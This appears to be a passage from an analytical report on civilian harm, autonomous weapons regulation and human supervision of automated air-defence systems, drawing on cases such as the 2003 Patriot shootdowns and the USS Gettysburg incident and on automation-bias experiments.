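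Orders alone had achieved little. ISAF commanders issued directives with similar aims in 2007 and 2008, but Lewis judged their effect negligible in *Improving Lethal Action* (2014). The 2009 directive was not very different in substance, but General Stanley McChrystal and the commanders below him pressed their troops hard to follow it. Lewis credits the biggest improvement to the 2010 version, which drew on what had gone wrong in past incidents.

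Such measures might improve both safety and effectiveness because misidentification harms civilians without helping the mission. CNA reports that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties for which American forces were responsible in Afghanistan. In February 2010, the crew of a Predator drone watched a convoy in Uruzgan province for about three and a half hours. Imagery analysts told the crew that children were present, but the troops on the ground never learned this, and helicopters attacked the convoy, causing 23 civilian casualties. Holding fire would not have made the mission less effective, since the convoy posed no threat.

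Avoiding collateral damage, by contrast, can conflict with the mission. When a bomb would kill both the fighters its crew is aiming at and their neighbours, holding fire spares the fighters too. Better identification will not ease that conflict, but a smaller warhead or a better angle may.

### How strong the evidence is

The evidence for this finding is limited. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis gives no figures for mission effectiveness and does not explain how its analysts measured it. Reliable counts of civilian casualties began only in 2009, the eighth year of the war, so there is no good baseline from before the reforms. A longer Pentagon study released under the same title, *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties*, drew on data from the theatre and extensive interviews. These sources are good for finding out why incidents happened but weaker for showing that restraint did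 not reduce mission effectiveness.

The analysts were also close to the policy. CNA says in *Civilian Harm Mitigation* that it led or contributed to every American government assessment of the subject. That gave it unusual access, but also means there has been little independent checking.

*Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns* (Kolenda, 2016) uses casualty figures to dispute critics' long-standing claim that restrictions beyond the law of war get American soldiers killed. Soldiers in firefights are the most likely to call for air strikes, so if the critics were right, deaths in firefights should have risen and stayed high after the directives that imposed such restrictions. Instead, the adjusted rate was 7% lower in 2012 than in 2006. Between 2010 and 2012, civilian deaths caused by international forces fell by 41%, and American deaths in ground fighting fell by 22% per deployed soldier.

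These figures are evidence against a large added risk to the troops, but they can't rule out a small one. The death rate spiked when reinforcements fought their way into Taliban strongholds, so a comparison that starts in 2010 may start near the peak. Troop numbers and tactics were changing at the same time, and there was no comparable force without the directives. Kolenda had also advised three ISAF commanders and helped to shape the reforms. General David Petraeus's 2010 directive complicates the case for restraint, because it lifted extra restrictions that some officers had added to McChrystal's directive, while tightening the rule on air and artillery strikes. Some of the earlier restrictions may not have improved safety at all.

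In his 2009 directive, McChrystal accepted that restraint "entails risk to our troops" but argued that alienating the population was a greater risk. Felter and Shapiro (2017) present evidence for that view in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy*. In Iraq, a typical incident in which the American-led coalition harmed civilians led to about two more insurgent attacks in the district over the next two weeks, and about 1.6 fewer tips from the public across the province in the following week. An ISAF study in Afghanistan found that attacks stayed higher for 14 weeks after ISAF killed civilians.

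This mechanism depends on the kind of war. Felter and Shapiro point out that a force fighting another state's army can mass its fire and take ground without tips from villagers, so civilian deaths do little to hinder it militarily. The Afghan result would therefore apply only partly to a war between states, where a force would still gain from not wasting weapons on farmers but would gain much less from winning local support.

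Effectiveness and safety don't improve automatically, either. Lewis used public data to assess American counterterrorism strikes in Yemen and Pakistan from 2012 to 2014, looking at success in killing senior leaders and in sparing civilians. Both improved only in Pakistan in 2013. In Pakistan in 2014, civilian casualty rates fell, but so did success against leaders, as critics of restraint would predict. In Yemen, both measures got worse in 2013 and 2014. Better equipment didn't guarantee progress either. CNA cites a study of one period in Afghanistan which found that drones had ten times the rate of civilian casualty incidents that crewed aircraft had, despite the drones' good cameras and small warheads. The causes included a complicated chain of command and poor information sharing.

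### American policy since 2022

Lewis warned in a 2013 report that nobody in the American military was responsible for preserving these lessons. Lessons soldiers had learned at checkpoints in Iraq had not reached forces in Afghanistan, and lessons from air strikes in Afghanistan had not reached the NATO forces that bombed Libya in 2011.

The Pentagon tried to fix this after an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in August 2022, and a department-wide instruction followed in December 2023. The plan created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and put specialists in the military commands. CNA's *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large Scale Combat Operations* (2024) divides the work into learning where civilians are and what they depend on, reducing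 harm to them, assessing what harm has occurred, and responding to it.

CNA argued that this work would help the United States adapt faster than its enemies, even in a large war. That is plausible where the work prevents misidentification, but the Afghan data don't establish it, for the reason Felter and Shapiro give.

In 2025, under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon moved to close the centre and the related policy office, and cut the specialists in the commands. Part of the structure survives because Congress had written the centre into federal law in late 2022. The department can shrink the centre but needs Congress to abolish it. The law of war still binds American forces, however few people they employ to help them comply. But a force that loses the staff who trace the causes of its mistakes can become less safe without becoming more effective, even if no commander has decided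 to accept more risk. No civilian-harm staff had reviewed the site at Minab.

### A safety system that gives way to the mission

Aircraft engineers have handled the same conflict by ranking their requirements. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fielding in 2014, takes control when the jet is about to hit the ground. Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into a hillside because they are disoriented, concentrating on a target or unconscious from a hard turn. Older systems only gave a warning, which an unconscious pilot cannot respond to.

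The designers worked to three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the mission, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions ranked last even though it was the purpose of the project.

The system predicts the jet's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. It also continually calculates an escape manoeuvre, in which it would roll the wings level and pull up hard. The system does not intervene when its data may be unreliable, even though this means missing some rescues, because its first priority is to do no harm. The mission is its second priority, so it waits until almost the last moment at which the manoeuvre would still work, later than an alert pilot would pull up. This lets a pilot fly low through a valley or dive at a target without interference. The pilot can also override the system.

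An earlier takeover would leave a wider margin above the ground but also interrupt deliberate low flying, and pilots tend to switch off systems that interrupt them. Taking over late to avoid disrupting the mission therefore probably saved more lives than a more cautious setting would have. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots, and each save usually kept a combat aircraft in service too.

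An autonomous weapon has a harder task than a ground-collision avoidance system, because it has to recognise things that move and hide rather than terrain that is already mapped. Its unnecessary interventions are also wrongful attacks, while an unnecessary pull-up rarely kills anyone. "Do no harm" can't come first in the same form, because a weapon that applied it literally would never fire. Weapon designers can still copy the practice of writing down which requirement yields when requirements conflict, before they set the trigger point.

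### Safeguards with a real price

Confirming a target takes time. Suppose a ship's radar stands 20 metres above the water and a missile approaches at a height of 5 metres. The radar can see it only once it clears the horizon, at a distance in kilometres of roughly

4.12 × (√20 + √5) ≈ 28.

At two and a half times the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in about 32 seconds, and a ten-second check uses almost a third of that time. Faster software helps a little, but a higher radar helps far more. A radar on an aircraft circling above the ship at 3,000 metres has a horizon of about 235 kilometres, which gives more than four minutes' warning. Much of this conflict between safety and effectiveness therefore comes from the radar's position, and a navy can avoid it by paying for an aircraft, as long as the aircraft is in place when needed. The crew in Uruzgan faced no such conflict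 because they had hours to check.

If a weapon may attack only while its operator can stop it by radio, safety conflicts with effectiveness whenever the enemy jams the link. Suppose jamming cuts the link on 40 missions out of 100, and operators would normally call off 3% of attacks as mistaken. Aborting whenever the link drops would give up 40 missions to prevent, on average, 1.2 wrongful attacks. Whether that is worth it depends on how much worse a wrongful attack is than a lost mission, and on whether the 3% figure holds where the enemy is jamming.

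Engineers can make the control link harder to jam. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect but which limits range and adds weight. A force can also let a drone finish its attack after the signal drops, as in Operation Spiderweb, but then nobody can call it off if a civilian walks into view.

Narrow target lists exclude some threats. A weapon that may attack only tanks will not attack a pickup truck full of fighters. Better cameras solve part of this problem, but whether a truck is a military target depends on who is using it and for what, which may not be visible from the air. The force as a whole loses less effectiveness than the weapon does, because an operator can still send a semi-autonomous weapon against the truck.

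Abort rules use up weapons. If a missile has to dive into empty ground whenever its identification of the target becomes doubtful, and this happens on one shot in five, the force needs 25% more missiles to complete the same number of attacks. Some loitering munitions can break off and circle again, which avoids most of this waste while the battery lasts. Deactivating a bomb that has lost its guidance loses almost no effectiveness, because the bomb would probably have missed anyway. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis recommended fuses that a crew or the weapon itself can deactivate when guidance fails.

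### Limits that are not for sale

Every safeguard discussed so far has a drawback that a commander might refuse to accept. Many lawyers and philosophers hold that some limits are instead constraints, which rule out an option before anyone weighs its benefits. If civilian deaths are simply weighed against benefits, a large enough benefit can outweigh them. That reasoning could justify bombing a bus full of civilians if it would frighten a government into surrender and save thousands of soldiers, but the law of war forbids the attack however many lives it would save.

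The main rules appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States never ratified it but accepts its three basic principles as binding. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions require attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets and to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm.

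Distinction is the closest to an absolute limit, but it can't mean that an attacker must be certain. If any chance of hitting a civilian ruled out an attack, the threshold would be 100% and nobody could fire. The protocol instead tells attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and the Pentagon's law-of-war manual adopted a similar presumption in 2023. Neither gives a percentage. In terms of the decision rule, the law puts a floor under the threshold:

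fire only if *p* > max(*pL*, *Cw* / (*Cw* + *Cm*)),

where *pL* is the least confidence the law allows in the circumstances. A commander may demand more confidence than *pL*, but a high cost for missed threats can't justify accepting less. For the ship under missile attack, whose harm ratio gave a threshold of 10%, the floor would matter as soon as a track could be an airliner. The floor protects civilians, and others such as wounded or surrendering soldiers. It doesn't protect friendly pilots, so friendly fire remains mostly a matter of weighing costs.

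Proportionality requires a commander to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. There is no agreed way to measure one against the other, but an attack is forbidden if the harm would be excessive relative to the advantage, so the commander cannot accept that harm as a trade-off.

The duty to take feasible precautions comes close to legally requiring commanders to choose the attack that endangers fewer civilians when two options would achieve the same military result. This gives the Afghan finding some legal weight, since a precaution that does not reduce effectiveness is hard to dismiss as infeasible. But "feasible" allows for military circumstances, so the duty weakens as the loss of effectiveness grows.

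There is less agreement on how much danger soldiers must accept to protect civilians. Felter and Shapiro recount an example from the philosopher Michael Walzer, about British soldiers clearing cellars in a French town during the First World War. Shouting a warning before throwing in a grenade would let any family inside answer, but it would also give any Germans there a chance to shoot first. Walzer holds that the soldiers had to shout, even though they could not protect civilians without putting themselves in more danger.

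### The Red Cross proposal and the reply to it

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a formal role under the Geneva Conventions, wants further fixed limits on autonomous weapons. Its *Future generations must be protected* (2024) called on states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest.

The case for banning unpredictable weapons follows from existing rules, because a commander can't judge proportionality without some idea of what the weapon will hit. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, note that a false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead directly to an attack, whereas advice from software does harm only if a person acts on it. A draft text from a UN group of government experts would therefore ban the use of weapons whose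 effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

That draft left out two limits that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers essential. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed prohibiting weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. It also proposed restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. A civilian bus, in its example, might carry troops for a while and then return to civilian use before the weapon strikes, whereas a tank would remain a military object. A weapon that targets tanks would remain legal even though tanks have crews, because its target profile represents the vehicle.

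Opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons reply that it could lead to more civilian deaths. CNA recommends that states compare how often autonomous and other weapons cause unintended engagements. If autonomous weapons do so less often, using them might count as a feasible precaution, which could give a commander who has one available a legal reason to prefer it. In Walzer's cellar example, a machine could go down the stairs first and hold its fire, because its owners can accept losing it.

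Human error is common. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, friendly fire caused 19 of 109 American casualties, by CNA's count. That figure doesn't show whether machines would make fewer mistakes, and no public comparison of fielded weapons settles the question. The Red Cross also has objections that would remain even if machines made few errors. It doubts that a machine could reliably recognise someone who is wounded or surrendering, and it expects anti-personnel weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

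CNA suggests starting where civilians are rare or easy to identify, such as under water and in air defence, and where the targets are missiles, aircraft or armoured vehicles. The Red Cross would allow many of the same uses. The two differ mainly over weapons that target people, and over whether to rule those out before anyone has evidence of how they perform.

### The November 2026 review conference

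Governments have discussed these limits for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Before the conference, the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on its legal status, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

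Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch negotiations, but it did not. Countries agreed instead to spend two more years working on a possible accord, with no commitment to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The conference president said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts may now draft an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol.

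The convention works by consensus, so one government can block a text that nearly all the others support. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee, where no country has a veto, backed a call for negotiations. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that nearly 100 states pushed for binding rules at the conference, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) attributes the weaker outcome to Russia's opposition in particular. The existing law of war still applies to autonomous weapons, and any binding protocol in 2028 will need the consent of the states that resisted one this year.

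## Human supervision and its record in air defence

Many proposals for regulating autonomous weapons rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. The longest record of how well people do this comes from air defence, where crews have supervised highly automated weapons since the 1980s. Investigators have published detailed accounts of several cases in which a crew failed.

### Approval, veto and preset limits

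A person can supervise a weapon in three ways. Under approval, the weapon doesn't fire until someone authorises each attack. Under a veto, it fires unless someone stops it. Under preset limits, someone decides where, when and at what the weapon may fire, activates it and plays no further part. In the American terms, approval makes a weapon semi-autonomous, a veto makes it operator-supervised, and preset limits alone leave it autonomous and unsupervised.

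In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains that the system has two modes of operation. In the semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement, which engineers call in-the-loop control. In the automatic mode, Patriot fires unless the operator halts it, which they call on-the-loop control. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

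Requiring approval can prevent a wrongful attack even when the operator does nothing, because the weapon does not fire unless the operator approves. Approval takes time for every track, including real threats, and needs enough people on watch to keep up. If the operator is far from the weapon, approval also needs a working link, and the weapon cannot attack if that link is lost.

A veto takes less time, and one person can watch many engagements. But an operator who is distracted, unsure or slow has in effect allowed the attack. If the link fails, the attack goes ahead unless the weapon's designers programmed it to abort.

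Preset limits need no communications link or staff during the engagement, though someone has to plan them and keep them current. They can rule out a whole class of mistakes, for example by forbidding fire into a corridor reserved for returning aircraft, but they don't protect a damaged jet that returns outside that corridor.

Air-defence crews usually sit close to their launchers, so they rarely lose the link to the weapon. They are more likely to lose contact with the units that know where friendly aircraft are.

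### A time budget for several missiles

Suppose several missiles attack the ship in the earlier example, whose radar sees a sea-skimming missile at 28 kilometres. The missiles fly at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, and the ship has to hit them at least 3 kilometres away. A missile reaches that distance 83 seconds after the radar first sees it. An interceptor that averages a kilometre per second needs 3 seconds to get there, so the ship must launch within 80 seconds of detection. If the radar and software take 10 seconds to establish a track and prepare a launch, the crew has 70 seconds for all its decisions.

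If a crew has *D* seconds available and handles one track at a time, taking *c* seconds for each decision, it can deal with *D*/*c* tracks, rounded down. At 15 seconds per decision, it can deal with four. Against missiles flying at two and a half times the speed of sound, the same calculation leaves about 16 seconds, enough for one decision. These figures are invented, but Fortune (2024) reported that Houthi fire in the Red Sea had at times left American sailors only seconds to decide.

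Now suppose six of the slower tracks appear at once. Five are missiles, and one is a returning jet that the software has mislabelled as a missile. The crew checks the tracks in random order. When it checks the jet, it notices the error half the time. It never mistakes a missile for a friendly aircraft, and every interceptor hits its target.

| Supervision | Missiles that get through, of 5 | Chance that the ship attacks the jet |
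|---|---|---|
| Approval | 1.7 | 33% |
| Veto | 0 | 67% |
| Preset limits only | 0 | 100%, unless the limits exclude the jet |

The crew reviews only four of the six tracks. If the ship needs the crew's approval to fire, it doesn't fire on the other two, whatever they are. If the ship fires unless the crew vetoes, it fires on both.

A second team that could make its own decisions would let the ship check all six tracks. Approval and the veto would then give the same result: no missiles would get through, and there would be a 50% chance of attacking the jet. The choice between them matters only for tracks that nobody has time to check. But extra operators won't help if one captain has to make every decision.

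Sorting tracks by the software's confidence also helps. If the jet were the track with the lowest confidence, the crew could check it first. Under a veto, the ship would then stop all five missiles and attack the jet half the time, without extra staff. This works only if the software's confidence is lower when it is wrong, which was often untrue of the image classifiers discussed earlier.

### How Patriot crews came to use automatic mode

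Patriot entered service in the 1980s, mainly as a defence against aircraft. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American missile defence system briefly operational in the 1970s. Safeguard was built to fight at the edge of space in a nuclear war, whereas Patriot works much lower, among ordinary air traffic, where it is far more likely to misidentify something. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode.

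In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used Patriot against Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that arrive too fast for a person to manage each step. Anecdotal reports described close calls with friendly aircraft, but crews shot none down. According to Hawley, the Army came home pleased with the system and then reduced its crews' experience and training. In a 1992 paper on what automation research implied for air defence, he argued without success for caution in using the automatic mode.

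### The two shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions, and the rules let the Patriot crew fire on such missiles in self-defence. The crew had less than ten seconds to decide, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a report on how the Army had handled the human side of the system.

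The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the classification rules were too broad. They covered the many anti-radiation missiles in use worldwide, although the known Iraqi threat would have justified much tighter criteria. The board also thought that the Tornado's IFF had probably failed, so a Patriot crew that trusted the system's classification would have had no friendly reply to contradict it.

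Commanders responded by having batteries put their launchers on standby. Patriot could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. In effect, this replaced the human veto over firing with a form of human approval.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer controlling several batteries, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. He intended only to prepare them, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor had its own seeker, but there was no ballistic missile for it to find, and it hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

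The safeguard failed because the director treated "ready" as a step before the decision to fire, when for a battery in automatic mode it was the decision. Hawley thinks the director either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to stop the missile after launch. Hawley considered that unfair and called it hindsight bias, because both crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

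American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the invasion, nine against ballistic missiles and two (18%) against friendly aircraft. After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to request permission. No more ballistic missiles came after the restriction, so its effect on missile defence is unknown.

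### Hawley's explanation

The Army asked Hawley's laboratory in 2004 to explain how it had got into this position. In the 2007 report, Hawley traces the shootdowns to decisions made years before the war. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully fix the problem. They assumed that operators would make up for the errors but never tested this, and warnings about the problem did not reach training or operating procedures.

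Training made crews unlikely to question the system's labels. They practised fixed drills, few of which required them to do so, and both they and their commanders took skill at these drills as proof that they were ready. The Army also put inexperienced people in key positions. Its training and culture taught crews automation bias by encouraging them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system without question.

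Hawley's account is more convincing than most explanations given after an accident, because he had made much of the argument 11 years earlier. But it can't show how much each cause contributed. He relies partly on classified findings that outsiders can't check, and nobody has put a better-trained crew through the same engagements. If the crew had known what the launcher switch did, they might not have shot down the F/A-18. Even a well-trained crew might have fired on the Tornado, with less than ten seconds and no IFF reply.

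### What the Army changed

The Army added a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to an engagement. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) reports that it replaced the practice of keeping launchers on standby. The Army also tested a fire coordination centre, similar to a warship's combat information centre, to give Patriot battalions a fuller picture than two people in a van could form. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to the training and taught crews how to question the system's labels.

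Despite these changes, Hawley reported in 2007 that friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that cause them were still "all-too-frequent" in a 2006 test of new software and the coordination centre. The official request to release the software mostly left out the human-performance problems. His team later demonstrated a training course that gave crews repeated practice with difficult cases. The results were good and units could acquire extra equipment, but Armed Forces Journal reports that units made little progress in changing how they taught.

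By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, which Hawley considers perhaps the most important change. But the Army had not substantially lengthened training, and crews still moved to other jobs before becoming fully proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. Hawley gives no error rates from before and after the reforms, so we can't tell how much safer the reforms made the system.

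### USS Gettysburg

The cruiser USS Gettysburg uses Aegis, a combat system that combines tracks from many sensors and controls the ship's missiles. In December 2024 the ship was in charge of air defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group in the Red Sea, which was fighting the Houthi movement in Yemen. Early on 22 December, local time, the Gettysburg fired on two F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier. The crew of the first jet ejected and survived. The missile fired at the second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

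U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of joint training among the causes. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. A shortage of tankers had cut an earlier joint exercise from ten days to two, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The cruiser's crew did not help plan that night's air strikes on Yemen, and many did not understand when or how the aircraft would return.

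Their equipment was also unreliable. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators on repeated IFF faults and the poor performance of Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share positions. Link 16 failed for about three hours that evening. The Houthis then responded to the American strikes with drones and cruise missiles, sooner than the crew expected.

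As the jets approached, the ship had to reduce its radar coverage because a helicopter was landing, and the radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead had developed a fault. A new watch was taking over in the combat information centre. The Washington Times (2025) reports that its members did not know the IFF was malfunctioning, so the F/A-18s appeared as unknown contacts. Observers on the ship thought all the friendly aircraft had already landed, and the crew took the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles.

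A voice then came over the radio: "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, an investigation found that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The cruiser launched both missiles within about a minute, so an order might have come too late for the first jet. But other friendly aircraft were in danger until someone gave one.

The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" given the information available on the ship. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) adds that they criticised sailors throughout the chain of command for failing to voice concerns and relying too much on the ship's technology. The crew lacked what the Navy calls "forceful backup", in which a crew member who sees a mistake presses the point until someone corrects it.

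Reports differ on whether equipment faults contributed. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures did, although the same article lists malfunctions in the IFF and the early-warning radar. TWZ is clearer, reporting that investigators counted the faulty IFF and data links among the circumstances of the captain's decision. The Navy later found the IFF problem on other ships. It has spent more than $55 million on correcting faults in Aegis and begun 15 training initiatives.

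The captain of Gettysburg chose to fire, so the ship was operating with human approval, a stricter form of supervision than the veto in Patriot's automatic mode. Approval failed because the captain relied on the same faulty picture as everyone else. A Patriot crew had trusted a wrong label, whereas sailors on Gettysburg treated a missing friendly label as a sign of danger, without knowing that the IFF equipment that should have supplied it was broken. Commanders could have reduced the risk beforehand by making sure that each new watch heard about the fault, which would have taken no time during the attack.

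### Which humans to compare a machine with

People make similar mistakes when software has little or no part in the decision, so the failures of automated systems are hard to interpret without a human baseline.

On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes, also an Aegis cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the Airbus for an Iranian F-14 descending towards them. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian IFF code. It suggested that stress had led crew members to interpret what they saw as the attack they expected.

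Advocates of automation can fairly cite Vincennes, because the crew got the airliner's altitude wrong even though the ship's equipment had measured it correctly. But altitude was only part of the evidence, and nobody knows whether software with authority to fire would also have shot down the airliner.

A year earlier, in May 1987, the crew of the frigate USS Stark made the opposite error in the same waters. They never fired at an Iraqi jet or the two missiles it launched, which hit the ship and killed 37 sailors. A baseline that counted only wrongful attacks would not include this error.

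The Kuwaiti case is more recent and less certain. On the morning of 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. People familiar with the incident suspected a Kuwaiti F/A-18 rather than a missile battery, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relays the same account from three people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. CENTCOM declined to comment on the F/A-18 pilot's role while it investigated. By September, a Congressional Research Service tally listed all three jets as lost to friendly fire, according to Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo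 amigo* (2026).

If those accounts are right, a trained pilot made the same mistake three times. A former American fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the normal procedure is to check for a friendly IFF code and, if there is none, to identify the aircraft by eye. Even a silent transponder would not have justified firing at jets that showed no hostile intent. Kuwaiti forces were on edge after the deadly drone attack at Port Shuaiba the day before. Three Iranian pilots later said on state television that their raid on an American camp had caused the confusion (Binnie, 2026, *Iran conflict 2026*), but they had an obvious interest in taking the credit.

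On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. Central Command's preliminary assessment attributes the crash to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). Central Command has not yet established whether anything hit the jet, or what part people and software played.

A fair baseline for an automated battery would be the crew it replaces, working with the same sensors and tracks. A fighter pilot is a poor baseline because a pilot can often fly closer to look, and a battery cannot. The comparison has to count missed threats, and it should also include a crew that uses the software as an adviser, since few forces would now choose between full automation and none.

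### The missing denominators

None of these cases gives an error rate. Patriot's 18% describes how far a crew could trust a decision to fire. The two shootdowns in about 41,000 coalition sorties come to roughly one per 20,000, which is closer to the risk a pilot faced on each flight.

Even the 18% is very uncertain. If the 11 engagements were independent samples of how the system performs, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 52%. But the crews changed how they operated after the Tornado was shot down, so the engagements weren't independent.

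Assessing the Gettysburg crew's record would require knowing how many friendly aircraft they had identified correctly, and in what conditions. The investigators counted more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack Navy forces since October 2023, according to Air Force Times. That figure indicates how busy the fleet was but does not show how many friendly tracks there were. No public count of any kind exists for the Kuwaiti pilot.

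The record also leaves out most successes. When an operator stops a wrongful attack, there is no wreck and often no inquiry, so published cases make human supervision look worse than it is. They can also make automation look better than it is, because a mislabelled jet may fly out of range before anyone fires. A force that wants to know whether supervision works needs to log every veto and near miss and later establish what each track was. Without that log, it can learn from accidents how supervision fails, but not how often, or whether people fail more often than machines.

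### Experiments on automation bias

Experimenters know the right answer to every trial, so they can count correct decisions as well as errors. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task. All had instruments that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students with the aid responded to it about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without. When the aid gave advice that the instruments contradicted, students followed the advice about 65% of the time.

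The best-known study in a security setting is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024). In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants made a first choice and could change it after receiving advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, depending on their group. The experimenters also varied how competent the adviser was said to be.

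People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and how competent the adviser was said to be also mattered. The results on experience suggest that giving military personnel a short introduction to AI could increase overreliance before deeper training reduces it. But the study compared people who already differed in experience, so it doesn't prove that training would change a person's reliance on AI in the same way.

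*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) tested how advice from a robot or AI affected simulated decisions to fire. In two experiments, participants briefly saw images of possible targets, judged whether each was an enemy and decided whether to launch a simulated missile from a drone. The adviser then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their judgement 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in the other. The advice lowered their accuracy from about 70% to about 50%.

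Professional training doesn't remove the effect. In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI to diagnose written cases with the help of a language model. Diagnostic accuracy was about 73% in the group whose advice contained deliberate errors in half of the cases, compared with 85% in the group whose advice contained none. The doctors could choose whether to consult the advice and had far more time than an air-defence crew.

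These experiments show that people often accept bad advice from software even when they have better evidence, but they don't show how often a weapon crew would. Students and members of the public have less training than a crew and nothing at stake, and experimenters usually make the software wrong more often than a tested weapon should be. Even a crew with complete automation bias can make fewer errors than a crew without the software. Suppose an aid is correct on 98 tracks out of 100, and an unaided crew on 90. A crew that follows the aid blindly makes two errors instead of ten, as long as the aid stays that accurate in combat.

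### Whether a veto makes a weapon safe

The usual argument for a veto is that a person can stop the machine if it makes a mistake. For this to work, the operator has to notice the engagement, have some evidence apart from the machine's label for the target, reach the right decision in time and know how to use the control. If a crew met each of these four conditions 80% of the time, independently of the others, its veto would stop about 41% of wrongful attacks.

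The record contains failures at each step. The battery received no IFF reply from the Tornado and had less than ten seconds to decide. The tactical director in the second Patriot case misunderstood the control. On Gettysburg, the available evidence did not reach the captain in a form that changed the decision.

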